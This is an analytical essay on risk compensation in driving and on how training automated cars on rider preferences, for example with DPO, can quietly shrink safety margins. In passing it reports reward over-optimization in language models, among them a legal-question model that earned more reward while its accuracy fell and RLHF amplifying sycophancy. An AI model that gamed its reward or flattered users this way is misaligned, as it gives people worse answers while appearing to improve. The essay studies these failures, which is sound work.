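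Some studies do find that belt laws failed. Calkins and Zlatoper (2001) compared 48 states in 1988 and found more traffic deaths overall where belt laws were in force. But comparing states in a single year can't easily separate the effect of a law from other differences between the states. Evans and Graham avoided much of this problem by comparing each state with its own past.

Studies of individual drivers have also produced conflicting results. In the Netherlands, Janssen (1994) asked people who normally drove unbelted to wear a belt on a freeway route, and they drove faster. Leonard Evans cites a test-track study in which putting on or taking off a belt made no systematic difference to speed, and concludes that f for belts lies between −0.1 and 0.2. A positive value would mean that belts make people drive more carefully, perhaps because fastening one reminds them that crashes happen.

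Together, these studies make it very unlikely that drivers take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety benefit of seat belts. It remains plausible that belted drivers put pedestrians and cyclists in more danger, which is the more worrying kind of compensation for a system tuned to its users' preferences. A seat belt still protects a driver who goes faster because of it, but it doesn't protect a cyclist the driver hits.

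### Cars that keep their own distance

Adaptive cruise control maintains the speed and following gap that the driver chooses. This relieves the driver of much of the work, so drivers can use up the safety gain by paying less attention as well as by driving faster.

In a simulator study, Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) found that drivers using adaptive cruise control went faster, came closer to the car ahead and braked harder in an emergency. Nilsson (1995) had drivers in a simulator approach a line of stopped traffic that adaptive cruise control couldn't detect. Drivers using the system had been told about its limits, but they still reacted too late and crashed more often than those driving without it.

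Stanton and colleagues (1997) found no difference in speed or headway with adaptive cruise control, but 4 of their 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. On a test track, Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) asked 18 people to press the brake whenever the lead car's brake lights came on. They responded within a safe time about a third less often when using adaptive cruise control.

Later research is more favorable on following distance. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, lists several simulator and field studies in which adaptive cruise control lengthened the gap to the car ahead and reduced tailgating. Settings may explain part of the disagreement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reports in *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) that these systems' default settings keep a longer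 gap than most human drivers do. Drivers who leave the default alone therefore get a longer gap without choosing it.

Drivers may use some of the added safety to go faster. IIHS followed 40 drivers in the Boston area for about four weeks, in cars with adaptive cruise control, some of which could also keep the car centered in its lane. *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering* reports that the probability of speeding was 77 percent when people drove manually, 95 percent with adaptive cruise control and 96 percent with lane centering added. Speeders exceeded the limit by an average of 6.1 mph when driving manually and about 7 mph with either system.

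IIHS estimates that an extra 1 mph raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 percent. Nilsson's fourth-power rule gives 6 or 7 percent for an increase from 63 to 64 mph, and the updated models give more. The IIHS estimate comes from a formula and leaves out the longer gap and the system's earlier, gentler braking. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so on stretches where they would have sped anyway. Some of the speeding may come from the buttons, which let drivers in both cars raise the set speed in steps of 5 mph.

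Drivers seem to pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were at least twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's lane-centering system as they were at the start. The change is gradual rather than deliberate, because each uneventful trip makes watching the road seem less necessary.

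Crash records show the net result of all these changes. Cicchino compared police-reported crashes in 17 states for BMWs and Nissan Rogues with and without partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. BMWs with partial automation didn't have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with a system that only intervened when the car left its lane. Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes on highways, but they also had fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have had it on. Something else about those cars or their drivers therefore probably explains the difference.

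The president of IIHS called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). It may show no clear safety benefit because drivers offset the longer following gaps by speeding and paying less attention. But perhaps it had little to add, since these cars already had other equipment that prevents the same crashes.

Automatic emergency braking is the best example of such equipment. It does nothing until a collision is close, then brakes if the driver doesn't. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, cites an IIHS finding that forward collision warning combined with automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes in half. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports newer data from the Highway Loss Data Institute, in which packages of crash-avoidance features reduced insurance claims on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Crash and claim rates reflect the effects of any extra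 risk drivers take, so compensation hasn't canceled the benefit. Most drivers also rarely feel emergency braking work, so they have little opportunity to learn how much it protects them.

### When is compensation likely?

Hedlund (2000) named four conditions that determine whether people compensate for a safety measure. They have to notice it, it has to affect them (by making driving easier or making them feel safer, for example), they need a reason to behave differently, and they need the freedom to do so. Anti-lock brakes meet all four conditions for a taxi driver who knows the car well, but drivers usually don't notice automatic emergency braking, so it doesn't meet the first.

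Elvik (2004) proposed six conditions that make compensation more likely, which Vrolix also reviews. They were meant for road users, but a company that sets the margin for a fleet of driverless cars can be tested against them too:

| Compensation is likelier if | Example among drivers | A company running driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is easy to notice | Better brakes, but not a beam hidden in the door | Holds, because engineers measure each improvement |
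| People had already adjusted to the risk it reduces | Drivers who slow down on a narrow road speed up on a wider one | Holds if the software slows down where its sensors are weak |
| The technical gain is large | A much longer view of the road ahead | Holds for major upgrades |
| It prevents accidents more than it reduces injuries | Anti-lock brakes more than airbags | Holds for most driving software |
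| A crash would do little material damage | A minor scrape | Mostly fails, because a serious crash can be very costly |
| Behaving differently brings a benefit | A shorter trip | Holds if riders reward it |

Research on airbags is a partial exception to the fourth condition. Some American studies of insurance claims and fatal crashes suggested that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively, even though airbags don't prevent crashes.

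When software sets the safety margin, better equipment doesn't by itself make the car drive less cautiously. Software with a fixed 2-second headway will still follow at 2 seconds after a mechanic fits better brakes. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't do much to compensate either, because they have little freedom to change the driving, which is Hedlund's fourth condition. In this respect, full automation removes a problem that remains in partial automation, where the driver can still choose a higher speed or look away from the road.

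But that freedom passes to the company, which knows far more about its cars than drivers know about theirs. A driver who hasn't noticed an improvement in emergency braking won't follow more closely because of it, but an engineer can calculate how much closer it would let the company's cars follow. Whether the company has a reason to reduce the gap depends partly on whether passengers want bolder driving. Mueller warns that the safety of self-driving cars will depend on whether they are designed to put avoiding crashes ahead of consumer preferences, such as exceeding the speed limit.

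People outside the car can compensate too. In a five-year American study by Herms (1972), cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones for the same number of people crossing. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful, which puts f below −1. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop might likewise step out with less warning, and then depend on the safety margin that a company may be tempted to reduce.

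A company could fit Wilde's theory better than drivers do. Nobody has found the target level of risk that the theory says drivers have, but a company can write one down, such as "no more crashes per million miles than a human driver". If it treats any safety beyond that target as spare, it will use each safety improvement to make the car drive faster or more smoothly, and the crash rate will stay the same.

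## Do passengers want automated cars to drive less cautiously?

Tuning an automated car to its riders' tastes shrinks the safety margin only if they like bolder driving, and in most experiments they don't. Riders in simulated automated cars tend to choose gentler driving than their own. If they make the same choices on real roads, optimizing for preference could make automated cars drive more cautiously than their riders do.

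### Driving and being driven

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the common assumption that people want a car to drive the way they do. Fifteen university students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a classroom projection screen and a gaming steering wheel. On a later day, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. To stop people from recognizing their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles in the steering.

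The researchers scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measurements such as time headway, braking distance and turning speed. The styles that people rated highest were significantly more defensive than their own driving. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 percent of people preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent had misidentified which style that was.

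A car that imitated these students would therefore have driven less cautiously than a car tuned to their ratings. This is encouraging, because drivers misjudge time and danger when they choose their speeds, and passengers' ratings may correct some of those mistakes. Basu and colleagues point to earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control.

However, the effect was significant in only two of the four tasks, a lane change with another car coming up fast and a stop at a red light followed by a left turn. In an easier lane change, the average choice was less defensive than the students' own driving. One student, unknowingly riding through a replay of their own driving, said it "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. The main statistical test also counted each of the 15 people several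 times, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Do other experiments agree?

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested fourteen people in a simulator with a Volkswagen Golf cabin on a motion platform. Participants drove along a highway, then let the automation drive while they adjusted its style on a screen, including its following distance and overtaking. They settled on a style that was slower and smoother than their own, with longer headways and a more central position in the lane. This was true of both aggressive and cautious drivers.

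Some of these differences probably have little to do with preference. A computer can stay centered in a lane and change speed more smoothly than a person at almost any setting, so those two differences might have appeared even if participants had chosen at random. Speed and headway are better evidence of preference because participants could influence both. But the sportiest preset stayed within safety constraints, so the experiment couldn't measure how many participants would have exceeded them.

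Passengers differ in how cautiously they want an automated car to drive. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns a person's driving style and can make it more aggressive or more cautious by shifting it 15 points on a questionnaire scale for aggressive driving, which runs from 11 to 55. Twenty-four people rode in a moving simulator that drove with a copy of their own style and with both altered versions. More than 20 percent preferred the aggressive version, and more than 25 percent preferred the cautious one.

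Personality seemed to explain part of the difference. Conscientious people tended to find the cautious version more competent and trustworthy than the version that copied their own driving style, while self-described fast drivers tended to prefer the aggressive version. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with so many comparisons among 24 people, some of the correlations may be due to chance. But if a fifth of riders do want a car that drives more aggressively than they would, selectable driving profiles would let them have one, whatever the average rider prefers.

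Openly aggressive driving is unpopular even among people who might be expected to like it. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful automated cars more than aggressive ones. In *Happy Driver*, Phinnemore, Cimolino and colleagues (2021) tested whether an excited mood changes this. They showed 182 people online a calming, neutral or exciting clip, followed by a 45-second video of conservative, moderate or aggressive driving. The aggressive style got the lowest ratings in every mood. However, the researchers used the heaviest traffic for that style to allow more lane changes, so viewers may partly have disliked the traffic.

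Riders disliked the aggressive style, but the similar ratings they gave the conservative and moderate styles matter more for drift. If riders barely distinguish between those two, a company could move from conservative to moderate for some other reason, such as fitting more trips into a day, without its ratings falling much.

Most of these experiments also compare an automated car with the passenger's own driving or with a deliberately aggressive car, whereas a company would compare its current software with a slightly bolder version. Suppose a rider follows the car ahead at 1.2 seconds when driving and would like an automated car to follow at 1.6. That rider wants the car to drive more cautiously than they do, just as Basu and colleagues found, but would still prefer the invented car's new 1.5-second headway to its old 2 seconds. Whether ratings favor caution or boldness depends on how cautious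 the car is at first, and a company that launches a very careful car has more room to make it bolder.

### From the first ride to the hundredth commute

A cautious car that drives at 90 km/h instead of 100 takes 80 seconds longer to cover a 20-kilometer commute, which hardly matters to a passenger in a simulator. For a commuter who makes the trip twice a day, 220 days a year, the difference adds up to almost ten hours. None of the experiments above put passengers in a hurry, so they provide little evidence of what people would choose when they are late for work.

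A first ride is also unusual because the passenger doesn't yet know what the car can do. Trust can grow quickly once people use a system on real roads. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times. Their trust and acceptance leveled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, which is much longer than most experiments on driving style last.

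The most useful evidence on repeated use comes from *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues, 2011), a study of 16 commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area. They borrowed a car whose adaptive cruise control offered headways of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds. On their first commute with it, the drivers spent 52 percent of the time at the longest setting. By their third commute, the shortest setting had become their favorite.

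Growing trust may explain much of this shift, but some of it could come from drivers learning to use the controls. The system returned to 2.2 seconds whenever a driver switched it on, and new users may have needed time to get used to changing it. The first commute may therefore exaggerate how much caution they wanted. Over the whole trial, the chosen settings averaged about 1.5 seconds, close to the 1.6 seconds the same people kept when driving manually. This is quite different from the simulator results, because the commuters ended up with roughly their own following distance instead of a longer one.

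Drivers followed much more closely with a second system, which received data by radio from the car ahead and could respond sooner. They could choose headways from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and they chose 0.6 seconds for 57 percent of the time they spent following. At 65 mph, that is about 57 feet (17 meters), according to *Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event*. If the system failed, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would travel two and a half times that distance before braking.

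The radio link makes a short headway less dangerous, so choosing one wasn't necessarily reckless. A researcher also rode along, the car ahead belonged to the experiment, and the longest headway available was 1.1 seconds. But drivers could have stayed at 1.1 seconds, and they mostly chose shorter headways. They treated the better technology as a reason to follow more closely, much as the Oslo taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes seem to have done.

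The commuters' preferences still differed a lot. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, eight of the 16 favored the shortest headway and four the longest. Traffic may also have influenced their choices. When drivers using the two longer settings switched the system off behind another vehicle, the actual gap was usually shorter than the one they had set, and Nowakowski and colleagues suspect that other cars had cut in. A commuter may therefore choose a shorter headway to keep other cars out, without wanting to be close to the car ahead.

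Other field studies give less reason to worry. *A Field Operational Test of Adaptive Cruise Control System Operability* (Fancher, Ervin and Bogard, 1998) found that ordinary drivers kept longer following distances with adaptive cruise control than without it. In the US Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), nearly 80 percent of drivers were consistently comfortable with the gap the system kept across a range of speeds. People who are comfortable with the existing gap have little reason to demand a shorter one, though they might not object to one either.

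People who trust automated cars more tend to prefer bolder driving. Lee, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?*, studied 36 people in partially automated cars and found that those with more trust preferred more aggressive styles and attempted fewer takeovers. Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, also found that trust helps predict which style a person prefers. Neither result proves that growing trust changes what people prefer, because people who enjoy fast driving may simply trust machines more.

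Time alone doesn't seem to make people more relaxed in automated cars. Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, had 28 people ride through the same simulated city twice, a year apart, and press a lever whenever they felt uncomfortable. Average discomfort was very similar both times, and the people who were most uncomfortable the first time tended to be the most uncomfortable the second time. But the participants took only a few short rides, so the study doesn't show how a year of daily use would affect comfort. Beggiato and colleagues think repeated successful trips could increase it.

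Bad experiences can reverse the process, at least for a while. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that trust fell after malfunctions and requests for the driver to take over, then recovered during error-free driving. If preferences follow trust, a close call would make riders want a more cautious car, but perhaps only for the next few trips. A company that collected daily ratings would mostly hear from riders who hadn't had a close call recently.

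The shift toward bolder driving is thus plausible but not well established. The most direct evidence comes from the commuters, who sat behind the wheel and could brake at any moment. Passengers in the back of a driverless taxi lack that control, so they may prefer cautious driving for longer.

### Where comfort and safety part

Passengers are good at noticing some kinds of danger. Beggiato and colleagues also had people approach a slower truck on a straight road. In the first year, the car came within 9.2 meters of the truck, with a minimum time to collision of 1.84 seconds. In the second year, it braked later and came within 2.7 meters, with a minimum time to collision of 0.84 seconds. Discomfort rose substantially. A company that tuned its car to reduce such discomfort would also increase the safety margin.

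Gentle braking has a similar benefit, because a car that brakes gently has to start early. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about 48 meters at 2 m/s² but only 24 meters at 4 m/s². A car that starts braking at 48 meters can still brake harder if the road turns out to be slippery or the car ahead stops short. Riders may also prefer caution they don't notice. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most people preferred a passive style that adjusted the car's position in its lane to oncoming traffic, although some participants hadn't consciously noticed the adjustment.

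Steady following is different, because a short headway feels just as smooth as a long one until the car ahead brakes. A short headway may not seem aggressive, either. In Schrum and colleagues' data, drivers who rated themselves as more aggressive drove faster and changed lanes more often, but didn't come significantly closer to the car ahead before slowing or changing lanes. That may be because they were free to overtake, so the result might not hold in heavy traffic.

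One of Nowakowski's commuters preferred the longer headways only because the ride felt smoother. If engineers smoothed the ride at a 0.6-second headway, that driver would have no reason to keep the extra margin. The researchers made the system gentler for the second half of the participants and found no significant effect on the headways they chose, though groups of eight are too small to rule out an effect.

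Passengers' comfort can also change when the driving doesn't. Approaches to red lights were among the most uncomfortable moments in the city rides, and Beggiato and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the car had detected the light. They suggest that the car tell passengers it has detected the light and will slow down in a few seconds. This message would be useful, but it could also make passengers comfortable with later braking.

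At a stop sign, the riskier choice can be more comfortable. Suppose a car approaches at 50 km/h, then brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s². Rolling through at 10 km/h instead of stopping saves about 2.5 seconds and spares the passenger the small jolt of a full stop. On most trips nobody is crossing, so the passenger sees no downside. But if someone steps out, the rolling car travels almost 3 meters for every second it takes to react.

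Passengers may be less cautious about pedestrians' safety than about their own. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred more aggressive driving in events involving pedestrians than in events involving other traffic. People also trusted the car more in the pedestrian events, so they may have thought it was handling them well. Another possible reason is that hitting a pedestrian is less likely to injure the passenger than hitting another car. If that is why, optimizing for passengers' ratings would protect pedestrians least, even though they have no car around them to absorb the impact.

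## How can training on user preference raise risk without anyone noticing?

Many riders want an automated car to drive more cautiously than they do, but they may still prefer the bolder of two careful versions. If a company trains its software on such choices, a mild preference can lead the software to choose the bolder driving almost every time, while the extra crashes remain too rare for raters to notice. Under the standard formulas for preference training, this can happen even when everyone answers honestly and the software learns exactly what they like.

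### From choices to behavior

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two behaviors' rewards, r, determines how often people prefer one to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 percent. Conversely, if people prefer a with probability P, the reward gap is ln(P / (1 − P)).

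Next, developers train the software to earn more reward. They also penalize it for moving far from its starting behavior, partly because the reward model is accurate only for behavior similar to what the raters judged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximizing

average reward − β × divergence from the starting behavior

The divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL) is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β is the price of moving away. The best solution has a simple form:

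new probability of a = starting probability of a × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all possible behaviors, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Because β divides the reward, a small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in behavior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. As β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model.

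Calculating Z is expensive, because it covers every behavior the software could produce. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(a) = β × ln(new probability of a / starting probability of a) + β × ln Z

The last term is the same for every behavior in a given situation, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. Developers can therefore train the software directly on preference pairs. For a pair with winner w and loser l, they minimize

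loss = −ln sigmoid(β × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π₀ is the starting probability and π is the new one. This shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model and in theory reaches the same optimum. Several research groups now use it for driving. According to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, their methods differ mainly in how they construct the pairs and adapt the loss.

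### Two driving styles

Suppose a car can drive in style A, which crashes once per million trips, or style B, which is slightly quicker but crashes twice per million. Raters prefer B 60 percent of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

The car starts by using each style on half its trips, so it averages 1.5 crashes per million. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. B's share rises to about 98 percent, and crashes rise 32 percent, to 1.98 per million. The trained car almost never uses A, although raters preferred it in two out of five comparisons.

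The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1, B's share would rise to 60 percent, matching the raters' votes, and crashes would rise by 7 percent. At β = 0.1, a 51 percent preference would bring B's share to 60 percent. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi used a β of 0.0001 in experiments on language models, though a training run of limited length may not reach the optimum.

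Raters are very unlikely to notice the added danger. If they took 10,000 trips in each style, the expected number of crashes would be 0.03 in total, so there is a 97 percent chance that they would see none. Even a crash would hardly affect the training. The Bradley-Terry model uses only which behavior won each comparison, so a loss caused by a crash counts no more than one caused by a jerky lane change. In 10,000 comparisons, one crash that turned a win for B into a loss would lower the reward gap from 0.4055 to 0.4050.

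The trade may be worth making, but a company that looks only at ratings never compares the benefit with the harm. If B is worth 50 cents more per trip to riders, it provides $500,000 of benefit for each extra crash. Most people would accept that if the crash scraped a bumper, but not if it killed someone.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They were studying flattery in language models, but the theorem applies to any measurable trait, including crash risk:

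change in average risk = Cov(risk, e^(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the starting probabilities, which is positive when riskier behaviors tend to have higher values of e^(r/β). In the two-style example, the formula gives an increase of 0.48 crashes per million. Training therefore raises risk only if the car's existing behaviors include risky ones that people like. A style that starts at zero probability stays there, however popular it would be, but a rare style can grow quickly. If B started at 1 percent of trips instead of 50, the same training would raise its share to 37 percent.

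### Ten small releases

A company that releases software regularly can repeat the trade many times. Suppose each release raises crash risk by 10 percent, which the company considers acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original risk. If the company compares each release only with the last one, it never sees an increase of more than 10 percent.

Drug researchers call this ratchet biocreep. As Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard of comparison for the next trial, so that effectiveness declines over successive generations.

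In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process in diagnostic software. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved. The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared updates only with the last approved version consistently let the software deteriorate, while policies that compared them with all previously approved versions limited the decline.

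In another simulation, however, comparing each update only with the last version produced the best average performance. The proposed updates there improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing updates only with the original version did worst, because the software could lose everything it had gained since. Comparing only with the last version is most dangerous when proposed updates keep moving in the same direction, which a steady user preference could cause.

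The effect of preference training can also compound over repeated rounds. With β = 1, one round in the two-style example raises B's share from 50 to 60 percent, which multiplies its odds by 1.5. If developers use the trained car as the starting point for the next round, B's odds grow by another factor of 1.5. Ten such rounds multiply the odds by 58, exactly as the one aggressive round did. The penalty limits only how far each round moves from its starting point, so it provides little protection if developers keep resetting that point.

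Wolf and colleagues found a related problem in their language models. Methods that built on later models often failed to recover from early mistakes, while starting each round from the original model was reliable.

### Why the changes might point the same way

Rasmussen's account of how organizations migrate toward the limit of acceptable performance gives a reason to expect drift in a steady direction. Rasmussen pictured that limit as one of three boundaries around an organization, along with economic failure and unacceptable workload. Small variations in how people work resemble the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push away from economic failure and workers push away from excessive effort, so the organization tends to move toward the limit of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while someone keeps running them.

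At a company that makes automated cars, the small variations are candidate versions of the software, and user ratings could add another push. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and ratings are a very poor measure of crash risk.

The account also suggests that investigators could miss the drift even after a crash. Rasmussen argued that when an organization is close to the boundary, removing one immediate cause of an accident still leaves another to trigger it. If a car that follows too closely hits the vehicle ahead on a wet road, investigators may blame the rain and not correct the following distance.

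*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift in a variety of scenarios. The simulation shows that the account is coherent, but because it was built from the theory, it can't establish how often real organizations behave that way. Rasmussen's theory also doesn't imply that riders always push the system toward danger, since their ratings push it away from the boundary if they reward caution.

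### Takeovers made out of impatience

Developers can also learn from drivers' takeovers, which seem especially informative because the driver has rejected the car's behavior and demonstrated an alternative. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turns takeovers into preference pairs in which the driver's action is preferred to the car's. The "driver" was a program with perfect knowledge of a simulated world. It took over when it predicted a collision or when the car's steering differed too much from its own. The method improved the overall driving score on a standard benchmark by 12.5 percent over the previous best, but its training data included no takeovers by drivers who were in a hurry.

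*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of everyday driving with a system that controls speed. Drivers in that study most often intervened to adjust the car's behavior to their personal taste when traffic didn't require it.

Schwager and colleagues then built a version that learns from these interventions and tested it on 43 people in a moving simulator. When a driver used the pedals, the system averaged its planned speed with the driver's corrected speed, smoothed the result and used it as the baseline for the next drive. It copied changes to the set speed without averaging. Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 55 to 23 percent. Everyone tried the adaptive version second, so familiarity may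 explain part of the improvement.

The original system always stayed at or below the speed limit, but the adaptive one could exceed it where the driver had done so. Schwager and colleagues limited the learning around sharp curves and recommend sorting interventions by cause before using the method on real roads. But they measured success by satisfaction and the frequency of interventions, and both can improve while the safety margin shrinks.

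When a system also steers through city traffic, drivers may take over more often out of fear than impatience. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partially automated driving systems. A keyword search of the transcripts found 138 mentions of taking over because the driver expected the system to fail, but only 14 of trip constraints, such as being in a hurry, and 6 of the car creeping slowly at intersections. These counts of mentions don't show how often each kind of takeover happened.

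Professional test drivers probably have even less reason to be impatient. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that humans initiated an average of 86 percent of disengagements in California tests in 2022 and 2023, some of them "out of an abundance of caution".

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told five participants to intervene when the planned behavior looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. The participants were supposed to put safety first, but an intervention doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

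Suppose a company collects 1,000 takeovers in which the driver changed the following distance, and 700 of those drivers moved closer, so 70% of the resulting preference pairs favor a shorter distance. If the other 300 drivers were all backing off in the rain, software that can detect rain could learn to keep a longer distance in rain and a shorter one otherwise. But if nothing in the sensor data distinguishes the two groups, the software will learn the impatient majority's preference for following more closely.

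The absence of an intervention is ambiguous too. Schwager and colleagues describe an earlier method that treats any stretch of driving without an intervention as good and reinforces it. Following too closely rarely prompts an intervention until the car ahead brakes hard, so such a method would count almost every minute of it as a success.

### Customers who leave

Ratings come only from people who still use the product. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 riders prefer a bold style and 400 prefer a cautious one. The company chooses the bold style, and half of the cautious riders leave. Of the 800 who remain, 75 percent prefer the bold style. The reward gap between the two styles has grown from 0.405 to 1.10, although nobody has changed their mind.

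This effect can also favor caution. If the company had chosen the cautious style and half of the riders who preferred boldness had left, only 43 percent of the remaining riders would prefer boldness, and training on their ratings would make the car more cautious. But the company would have lost 300 customers instead of 200, so a team that optimizes for retention would still want a bolder car.

Nordhoff's interviews include drivers who reduced their use for opposite reasons. One used Tesla's system less after regulators ended its practice of rolling through stop signs. Another mostly stopped using releases that seemed unsafe. If the company looks only at total hours of use, it can't tell these drivers apart. It needs to ask drivers why they used the system less, or at least check which release came before the drop.

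### When the reward model is wrong

Real reward models can mispredict people's choices, and training tends to favor outputs that they mistakenly reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the least acceptable of three outputs earns the highest reward. That output starts with a probability of 2 percent. Light training barely changes its probability, but heavy training makes it common.

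Much the same can happen to safety even if the reward reflects riders' tastes accurately. Suppose a car has three styles:

- a jerky style, with a starting share of 49 percent, a reward of 0 and 2 crashes per million trips
- a smooth and cautious style, with a starting share of 49 percent, a reward of 1 and 1 crash per million
- a smooth style that follows closely, with a starting share of 2 percent, a reward of 1.3 and 4 crashes per million

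The optimum formula gives these results:

| Training | Share of close following | Average reward | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| β = 1 | 4% | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| β = 0.2 | 15% | 1.04 | 1.47 |
| β = 0.1 | 45% | 1.14 | 2.35 |

Light training makes the car safer, mostly because it replaces the jerky style with the cautious one. Once the jerky style has almost disappeared, further training mainly replaces cautious driving with close following. A company that checked safety only after the first few rounds could reasonably conclude that pleasing riders also protects them.

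In a similar pattern, which researchers call reward over-optimization, the training score keeps rising while actual quality improves at first and then declines. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces this finding to 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used a stronger reward model to measure actual quality.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on legal questions earned steadily more reward as its answers got worse. The answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 percent. The KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01 at that point, so staying close to the original model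 by this measure didn't prevent the damage.

Better reward models help only to some extent. Some now reason before giving a score and do better than simpler ones on validation tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that these gains shrink and often reverse once developers train another model against the scores. Wolf and colleagues found that collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model reduced over-optimization from round to round, but a small amount remained after four rounds. They used small language models, with a larger model in place of human raters, so the figures may not carry over to cars.

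Training on user preference can raise risk when raters overlook more danger in the driving styles they like, as they might with a car that follows closely but smoothly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks behaviors correctly. Likewise, raters who overlooked the same amount of danger in every driving style would do no harm.

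### When the argument fails

The two-style example assumes that people prefer the riskier style. If raters instead preferred A 60 percent of the time, training would raise A's share to 98 percent and reduce crashes by 32 percent. Most of the simulator studies suggest that passengers prefer cautious driving, so this could realistically happen, at least with a car that starts out driving more boldly than its riders want.

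The example also assumes that raters don't notice near misses. Suppose instead that they always choose A when B's trip included a near miss, and otherwise choose B 60 percent of the time. If near misses happen on 1 percent of B's trips, B still wins 59.4 percent of comparisons, and its share after training is still about 98 percent. Near misses would have to happen on one in six of B's trips for raters to choose the two styles equally often.

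Near misses matter much more if the company asks people to judge a style after many trips. Over 100 trips in style B, about 63 percent of riders would have at least one near miss. If all of them then chose A, B would win only 22 percent of comparisons, and training would almost eliminate B. This depends on riders remembering the near miss, and trust in automated cars can recover after a period of error-free driving.

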